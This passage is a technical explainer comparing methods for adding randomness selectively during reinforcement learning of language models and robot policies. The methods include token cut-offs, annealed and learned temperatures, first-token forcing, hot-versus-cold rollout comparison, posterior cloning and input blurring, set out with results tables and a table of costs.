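High temperatures may also make deployment safer by exposing rare failures in simulation, where they do less harm. In 100,000 simulated decisions, the one-in-a-million action has a 90% chance of never appearing at T = 1, but would appear about 11 times at T = 1.6.

The simulation can also estimate how often the failure would occur at T = 1. Under importance weighting, each occurrence at T = 1.6 counts as about 0.009 of an occurrence at T = 1. The eleven occurrences in 100,000 decisions therefore count as about 0.1, which recovers the original rate of one in a million. As in training, when failures depend on long sequences of tokens, the weights become very uneven and the estimate becomes much less reliable.

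Finding a failure does not change the robot unless engineers then add a limit to prevent the failure, collect demonstrations of how to recover from it, or penalise it in further training.

Training with more randomness may make a policy more robust, even if it later acts without any. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) trained a simulated one-legged robot with different values of α, the weight on entropy in the training objective, then tested each policy without sampling under disturbances of varying strength. At a moderate disturbance of 0.5, the policy trained with α = 0.1 succeeded 31% of the time, compared with 67% for α = 0.4 and 54% for α = 0.5. The results varied a lot between runs, and α isn't the sampling temperature T. Still, they fit the idea that a policy which learns to cope with random actions stays farther from states where it could fail.

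Both uses of randomness depend on how well the simulator matches the real world. SimpleVLA-RL's policies, for example, succeeded much less often on real robots than on simulated two-armed tasks. The tasks weren't all the same, which may explain part of the gap, but real attempts probably also failed for some reasons that never came up in simulation. Raising the temperature can't reveal hazards that the simulator leaves out, such as collisions with people when it doesn't include any.

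## Ways to add randomness only where it helps

A single temperature adds randomness to every token, including the ones the policy already gets right. Researchers have tried to add randomness more selectively, based on the tokens' probabilities, their position, the rewards of earlier rollouts, the amount of data behind an action, or the similarity between situations. Most tests so far have used language models solving math problems, where a bad token only wastes computing time.

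### Cutting off the tail

The simplest approach keeps the high temperature but removes unlikely tokens. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose total probability exceeds a threshold p, often 0.95 according to Dang and colleagues. Min-p sampling keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the most likely token's, the same relative threshold discrete BCQ uses to choose candidate actions. Both methods then rescale the probabilities of the remaining tokens.

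The sampler can apply the cut-off before or after it divides the logits by T, and the order changes the result. The table shows the effect in the 256-bin example at T = 1.6.

| Cut-off | Bins kept | Rare useful bin | Useless bins together |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 256 | 0.84% | 26% |
| Top-p 0.95, before tempering | 2 | 0% | 0% |
| Top-p 0.95, after tempering | 209 | 0.88% | 23% |
| Min-p 0.05, before or after | 2 | 0% | 0% |
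| Min-p 0.01, before tempering | 2 | 0% | 0% |
| Min-p 0.01, after tempering | 3 | 1.14% | 0% |

Four of the five cut-offs fail. Three keep only the two common bins, so the policy cannot find the action that solves the task at any temperature. The fourth, top-p applied after tempering, keeps the useful bin but also 206 of the 253 useless ones, because the flattened tail holds so much probability that top-p must include most of it to reach its threshold.

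The last row uses a well-chosen cut-off. If all seven tokens of a robot command follow this distribution, the useful bin appears in the right place, with no useless bin elsewhere, once in 88 commands, compared with once in 750 without the cut-off. Only three bins are left, so the operator could also raise the temperature much further. At T = 5, the useful bin would get 14% of the draws.

However, the policy's probabilities aren't enough to choose the right threshold. A min-p of 0.001 after tempering would keep all 256 bins. For top-p before tempering, only thresholds between 0.990 and 0.991 keep the useful bin and drop the useless ones. If the policy had given the useful bin the same probability as the useless ones, no threshold would separate them. A top-p of 0.9 would even remove the reach for the can from the right, which the operator used in 5% of the recordings.

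### Different temperatures for different tokens and rollouts

The sampler can also vary the temperature instead of deleting tokens. *Exploring Multi-Temperature Strategies for Token- and Rollout-Level Control in RLVR* (Zhuang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tests two ways of doing this. Its token-level rule compares the entropy of each token's distribution, measured before sampling, with that of recent tokens. If the entropy is among the highest, for example in the top 40%, the sampler uses a high temperature, and otherwise a lower one. The reasoning is that high-entropy tokens tend to be choices about how to proceed, while low-entropy tokens tend to be parts of facts or calculations.

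They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, with eight rollouts per problem. The table shows its accuracy on two years of the AIME competition, averaged over 256 attempts per problem, and the chance that at least one of those attempts is right.

| Training temperature | AIME 2024, average | AIME 2024, best of 256 | AIME 2025, average | AIME 2025, best of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
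| Before this training | 9.3% | 56.0% | 5.8% | 44.4% |
| 1.0 | 18.0% | 54.8% | 9.9% | 51.7% |
| 1.2 | 17.5% | 57.4% | 10.6% | 53.3% |
| Varied by token | 23.5% | 55.4% | 11.5% | 40.5% |

The average improved, but on AIME 2025 the best-of-256 score fell below the untrained model's. This is the narrowing Yue and colleagues described, which a method for exploration should prevent. The gap between this score and the one at a fixed temperature of 1.2 is about four of the test's 30 problems, so it may partly be luck. In a second experiment on another small model, the token-level rule kept up until about step 100 and then declined sharply, although its training rewards still looked normal.

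In a robot, a rule that raises the temperature for the most uncertain tokens would mostly add jitter. Jitter between neighbouring bins can have more entropy than a choice between two routes, and the earlier 256-bin distribution with the rare useful bin has less entropy than either.

The rollout-level version gives each attempt at a problem its own temperature. Zhuang and colleagues found that no single temperature from about 1.4 upwards trained the model well. A mixture of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4 matched the best single temperature early on and surpassed it at step 95. Even a mixture of 1.0 and four temperatures between 1.8 and 2.1 did as well as 1.0 alone. Accuracy was 51% when the four higher temperatures were between 2.8 and 3.1, compared with 56% for the best setting.

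This robustness makes sense given how GRPO compares rollouts. If the attempts at T = 3 produce nonsense, they fail, and the attempts at T = 1 still provide successes to learn from. The very hot attempts then use computing time without contributing much, so the mixture is mainly useful when the operator doesn't know the right temperature. On a physical robot, those failed attempts would also be dangerous.

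### Exploring early and settling down later

The annealed decoding that Yang and colleagues propose in *Let It Calm* uses position. The first tokens of an answer set its direction, so the sampler starts hot and cools as the answer grows. For token number t, the temperature is:

T(t) = max(1 + T_max − exp(t / d), T_min)

T_max is 1.2, and d sets how slowly the temperature falls. d starts at 25 and grows by 5 with every training step because answers get longer during training. The sampler also keeps the first few tokens at T = 1 to preserve the stock phrases the model always begins with.

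Under this formula, the hot phase is short. With d at 25, the temperature drops below one after five tokens and reaches its floor, T_min = 0.1, after 19. By training step 100, it drops below one after 96 tokens and reaches the floor after 390, so the model still writes most of a 1,000-token answer at a temperature of 0.1. The gain over a fixed temperature of 1.2 could therefore come from the cold ending as much as from the hot start. Testing a schedule that starts at 1.0 and cools in the same way would separate the two effects.

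Yang and colleagues do have separate evidence that early choices matter more. When they made a Llama model with eight billion parameters branch into several continuations at different points in an answer, early branches led to better majority votes than late ones. In training, annealing beat fixed temperatures of 0.6, 1.0 and 1.2 with three reinforcement-learning algorithms, although its lead shrank when they raised the number of rollouts per problem to 16.

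An independent comparison was less favourable to annealing. In *Look Inward to Explore Outward*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) trained two other models with annealing and with fixed temperatures. On average, annealing beat a fixed temperature of 1.2 by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

The average uncertainty about the next token doesn't have to fall as the text grows. Yang and colleagues argue from information theory that it does, and it did fall in their measurements. But in the earlier example where 1,000 equally likely tokens can follow A, entropy rises from 0.33 nats for the first token to more than six for the second.

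The order of tokens within a robot command is only a convention, so lowering the temperature from the first number to the seventh would arbitrarily explore the sideways position more than the state of the gripper. Lowering it over a whole rollout seems more sensible when the route matters most. But if the approach is easy and the task needs an unusual grasp, this would reduce exploration just when the robot needs it.

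### Forcing a different first token

In *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, Kim and No (2026) limit early exploration to the first token, which in mathematical answers is usually a word such as "First", "Let" or "To". They tested a language model with seven billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The most likely first token had an average probability of 65%, and the 20th most likely had about one in 77,000. But the model solved 87.7% of the problems when forced to begin with the most likely token and 85.4% when forced to begin with the 20th.

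Unlikely openings were therefore hardly more likely to be bad choices here, and different openings led to different solutions. Raising the temperature is a poor way to explore them. At T = 2, the 20th most likely first token still has only a 1.4% chance of appearing at least once in eight rollouts, and every later token becomes more random too.

A method called REFT takes the 20 most likely first tokens, picks four uniformly at random, and gives each a quarter of the rollouts. The model writes the rest of each answer as usual. REFT does not apply an importance weight to the forced token, because that correction would restore the model's original preference.

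They compared REFT with other ways of varying the rollouts, training the same three-billion-parameter model on GSM8K each time with eight rollouts per problem.

| How the rollouts vary | One attempt | Best of 8 | Best of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 84.5% | 95.4% | 98.6% |
| Temperatures from 1.0 to 1.4 across rollouts | 85.1% | 95.5% | 98.3% |
| T = 1.2 on the most uncertain tokens | 85.7% | 95.7% | 98.0% |
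| T = 2 on the first token only | 85.6% | 95.8% | 98.6% |
| REFT | 86.3% | 96.1% | 99.4% |
| REFT's rule at the most uncertain early position | 85.4% | 95.5% | 98.0% |

REFT was the only method to improve on ordinary sampling in all three columns, but the differences are small. In the first column, its lead over raising the temperature on the uncertain tokens is eight of the test's 1,319 problems. The pattern is more convincing because REFT also helped on seven other models. For instance, it raised the seven-billion-parameter model's average score on four harder mathematics tests from 37.6% to 43.8%.

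Moving the rule to the most uncertain of the first 64 tokens gave worse results, which counts against the idea that exploration should happen where the model is uncertain. By that point, the model is in the middle of an argument, and a forced token can disrupt the reasoning.

The method depends on the first token being almost harmless, which is true of "Let" but not of a motor command. In the 256-bin example, the 20 most likely bins include the useful one and 17 useless ones. REFT's rule would try the useful bin in one group out of five, compared with about one in 15 for groups of eight at T = 1.6, but 85% of its rollouts would begin with a useless movement. That trade might be worth making in a simulator but not on a real arm. DORA also picks from a list of candidates, but it scores whole actions first, which removes some of the bad ones.

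### Letting rewards set the temperature

All of these rules rest on someone's guess about where exploration helps. Another approach is to learn the temperature from the rewards. TAMPO, the method of Dang and colleagues, maintains a probability for each of ten temperatures from 0.6 to 1.5 and draws one for each training step. After the rollouts finish, it calculates how likely each rollout would have been at each of the ten temperatures. It raises the scores of the temperatures that make a successful rollout most likely and lowers the scores of those that make a failed rollout most likely. This takes no extra rollouts, because the calculation reuses the ones from training.

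In the 256-bin example, a success with the most likely bin would favour a temperature of 0.6, while a success with the rare useful bin would favour 1.5, the top of the range, because that bin's probability keeps rising until the temperature reaches about 2.2. The temperature therefore goes up only if unusual rollouts are sampled in the first place and succeed often enough to outweigh the usual ones.

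In the comparison of training temperatures described earlier, a model trained with TAMPO solved 44.5% of problems on average, against 42.6% for the best fixed temperature. With eight attempts, the figures were 63.8% and 62.1%. The learned temperature first settled near 1.3, then drifted down.

The result is sensitive to tuning. TAMPO uses top-p with a threshold of 0.7 to choose among temperatures. A threshold of 0.5 gave an average of 42.2%, and always taking the highest-scoring temperature gave 40.9%, worse than any fixed temperature tested. TAMPO's lead over the best fixed temperature is smaller than the spread across these settings.

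TAMPO still applies one temperature to all tokens in a step. IntroLLM, a method from Zhou and colleagues, adds a small network that can change the temperature at each token. The network takes the language model's internal state as input and either keeps the current temperature or draws a new one between 0.6 and 1.5. GRPO trains this network and the language model in turn, using the same rewards.

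They trained models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters on mathematics and re-ran the competing methods. The single-attempt columns show averages over six tests, and the best-of-eight columns show averages over three of those tests.

| Temperature in training | 1.7B, one attempt | 1.7B, best of 8 | 4B, one attempt | 4B, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 27.7% | 57.7% | 37.6% | 68.0% |
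| 1.0 | 28.9% | 56.1% | 38.5% | 68.4% |
| 1.2 | 29.4% | 59.6% | 39.6% | 68.2% |
| Annealed from 1.2 to 0.1 | 29.4% | 59.7% | 39.7% | 68.8% |
| TAMPO | 28.3% | 59.4% | 38.8% | 69.2% |
| IntroLLM | 30.5% | 61.8% | 40.9% | 73.5% |

IntroLLM came first in every column, while TAMPO scored lower than a fixed temperature of 1.2 on single attempts. The largest gap, in the last column, amounts to two more problems solved on a test of 30, two on a test of 40, and six on a test of 500. Each model also kept its own temperature rule during the test, so the scores reflect both what the model learned and how it sampled afterwards.

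The learned temperatures partly support the hand-written rules. On average they fell during an answer, as in annealing, but they also peaked several times in each answer, often at words such as "assume" and "consider". They were higher for harder problems. Over the training run, they rose, fell and rose again, which none of the fixed schedules would produce.

On the larger model, a version that drew a new temperature at every token scored 47.9% on three tests, while one that chose a single temperature per problem scored 49.4%. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower score to the extra variance from changing the temperature so often. IntroLLM, which can leave the temperature unchanged, reached 50.8%.

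### Comparing hot and cold rollouts

*TGRL* (Lin, Wang et al., 2026) tries to measure whether exploration helped on each problem. For every problem, the policy produces one cold rollout at T = 0.3 and three hot ones at T = 1.2. GRPO's advantage compares each reward with the mean of all four, but the policy trains only on the hot rollouts.

Suppose one of the three hot rollouts succeeds. If the cold one fails, the successful rollout gets an advantage of +1.73 and the two hot failures get −0.58 each, for a total of +0.58 across the hot rollouts. If the cold one succeeds, the hot rollouts get +1, −1 and −1, for a total of −1. If all three hot rollouts fail, they would normally provide no training signal in GRPO, but here they get a negative advantage when the cold rollout succeeds.

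TGRL also gives some tokens more credit than others. For each token of a hot rollout, it computes the distributions at T = 0.3 and T = 1.2 from the same logits and measures the difference between them with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The tokens where the two distributions differ most get the largest weights.

The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests for models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, with four rollouts per problem. DAPO is a variant of GRPO with dynamic sampling and a looser limit on updates.

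| Training | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 60.8% | 62.7% |
| GRPO, all rollouts at T = 0.3 | 66.5% | 65.1% |
| GRPO, all rollouts at T = 1.2 | 67.0% | 66.2% |
| DAPO | 68.0% | 68.6% |
| TGRL, equal credit for all tokens | 68.2% | 67.8% |
| TGRL | 69.4% | 70.2% |

Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.2 gained only about half a point on the smaller model and one point on the larger, less than either part of TGRL added. TGRL also did well outside mathematics, completing 86.7% of the text-based household tasks in ALFWorld, compared with 80.4% for PPO, the best of the other trained methods. However, it did worse than PPO on tasks that involve heating something, succeeding 71.4% of the time compared with PPO's 89.5%.

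It is less clear that the method works for the reason Lin and colleagues give. A single cold rollout gives a very noisy estimate of the gain from exploring. If both temperatures succeed half the time, the true gain is zero, but by their variance formula the measured gain has a standard deviation of 0.58 on a scale from −1 to 1. TGRL also trains the tempered policy, and adding the same amount to every rollout's advantage leaves such a policy's average update almost unchanged, as in the earlier case of equal advantages. The cold reward can make the updates less noisy or change their size, but it probably can't steer them towards exploration by itself.

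The token weights can also undervalue important choices. An exactly even choice between left and right has the same distribution at every temperature, so the divergence is zero and the choice gets almost no credit, however much depends on it. Exact ties are rare, but a nearly even choice between two good routes would also get little credit.

### Widening the policy where demonstrations are thin

None of these methods accounts for how much data a probability is based on. Posterior behavioural cloning, the practical method that Wagenmaker and colleagues derive from their coverage theory, estimates this from how much the predictors in an ensemble disagree.

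All the predictors learn the demonstrator's actions, but they come out slightly different. The data make their predictions agree in familiar scenes but leave them free to differ where examples are scarce, so their disagreement shows how weakly the recordings constrain the prediction. The policy then learns a distribution that is wider where the predictors disagree and stays close to the recorded actions where they agree.

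Suppose five predictors give sideways displacements between 0.29 and 0.31 in a common scene, and between −0.2 and 0.5 in a rare one. Posterior cloning would widen the policy very little in the common scene and a great deal in the rare one. Raising the temperature would widen a bell-shaped policy by the same factor in both.

One use of such a policy is best-of-N sampling, which chooses among several candidates. The candidates need to differ, so the wider distribution should help most in thinly covered scenes. But plain noise, added without regard to uncertainty, can be enough. On Can, a simulated task from the Robomimic benchmark in which a robot arm moves a can, it did better than posterior cloning with 1,000 rollouts.

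One possible reason is that some useful variations lie in scenes the operator covered well. If every recording shows the same slightly poor grasp, the predictors agree on it, which gives posterior cloning no reason to try another. The method explores actions the demonstrator might have taken, and these aren't always the ones that would work best. Predictors with the same design can also make the same mistake, in which case their agreement is misleading.

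### Borrowing actions from similar situations

Random changes to separate actions also tend to cancel out. If a robot adds independent noise to its sideways movement five times a second, the hand trembles around its usual path and seldom takes a different one. The TMRL paper, presented at the robotics conference RSS in 2026, criticises independent action noise as jitter for this reason. Its method adds uncertainty to the policy's input instead. Blurring the input makes similar situations indistinguishable to the policy, so it produces actions that belong to any of them.

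Suppose the operator always reached for a can from the left, but for a bottle in almost the same place from the right. The policy reaches for the can from the left when the image is sharp, but if the image is blurred, it may mistake the can for the bottle and start a complete reach from the right, with a position, wrist angle and grip that fit together. High-temperature sampling would have to find that combination one token at a time.

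Blurring the input makes the policy less precise as well as less certain. A reach that suits a bottle three centimetres away may miss the can, so the policy needs a sharp view again for the final approach. Blurring also can't produce a movement that the operator never made in a similar situation. If the operator only ever grasped objects, blurring won't lead to a push, whereas sampling a few unlikely tokens might. The policy probably also has to train on blurred images beforehand, because they are outside an ordinary clone's training data.

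### What the methods cost

The methods differ less in computation than in what has to be true for them to work.

| Method | Extra cost | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Top-p and min-p | Almost none when sampling, but the trainer has to rescale its probabilities | Good rare actions lie above the cut-off |
| Higher T on uncertain tokens | Tracking each token's entropy | Important choices are the uncertain ones |
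| Several temperatures per problem | Wasted rollouts at the hottest settings | At least one temperature works |
| Annealing | A schedule to tune for each model | Important choices come early |
| REFT | None measurable | The first token barely affects success |
| TAMPO | None measurable | One temperature suits a whole training step |
| IntroLLM | 13% longer training | Rewards can teach thousands of small choices |
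| TGRL | One rollout in four doesn't train the policy | One cold rollout is a fair comparison |
| Posterior cloning | Training several predictors first | Disagreement reflects missing data |
| TMRL | A policy that can act on blurred inputs | Similar situations call for similar actions |

The reported running times come from different machines and models. Dang and colleagues report that 200 training steps took nearly ten hours both with and without TAMPO. IntroLLM increased the smaller model's training time from 3 hours 5 minutes to 3 hours 29 minutes. In Kim and No's tests, generating rollouts with REFT took as long as with ordinary sampling, while the two multi-temperature methods and a third that branches at uncertain tokens took between 1.34 and 4.81 times as long. Zhuang and colleagues had described their methods as requiring no extra computation, so the added time may depend heavily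 on the software.

A method that does more work per step can still finish sooner. TGRL reached a target accuracy in 6.4 hours, while DAPO took 10. These figures don't include the time spent finding good settings, which may be the larger part of the total time for annealing and TAMPO.

On a real robot, attempts are usually harder to get than computation. TAMPO, IntroLLM and TGRL learn where to explore from rewards, so the robot has to make some bad attempts first, and they get little guidance when nearly every attempt fails. Posterior cloning suits this setting better because it does its extra computation before the robot moves and needs only the demonstrations. However, it replaces the original cloning step, so an operator who has only a finished policy and no access to its training data can't use it. That operator can still change the temperature or cut off the tail of the action distribution.
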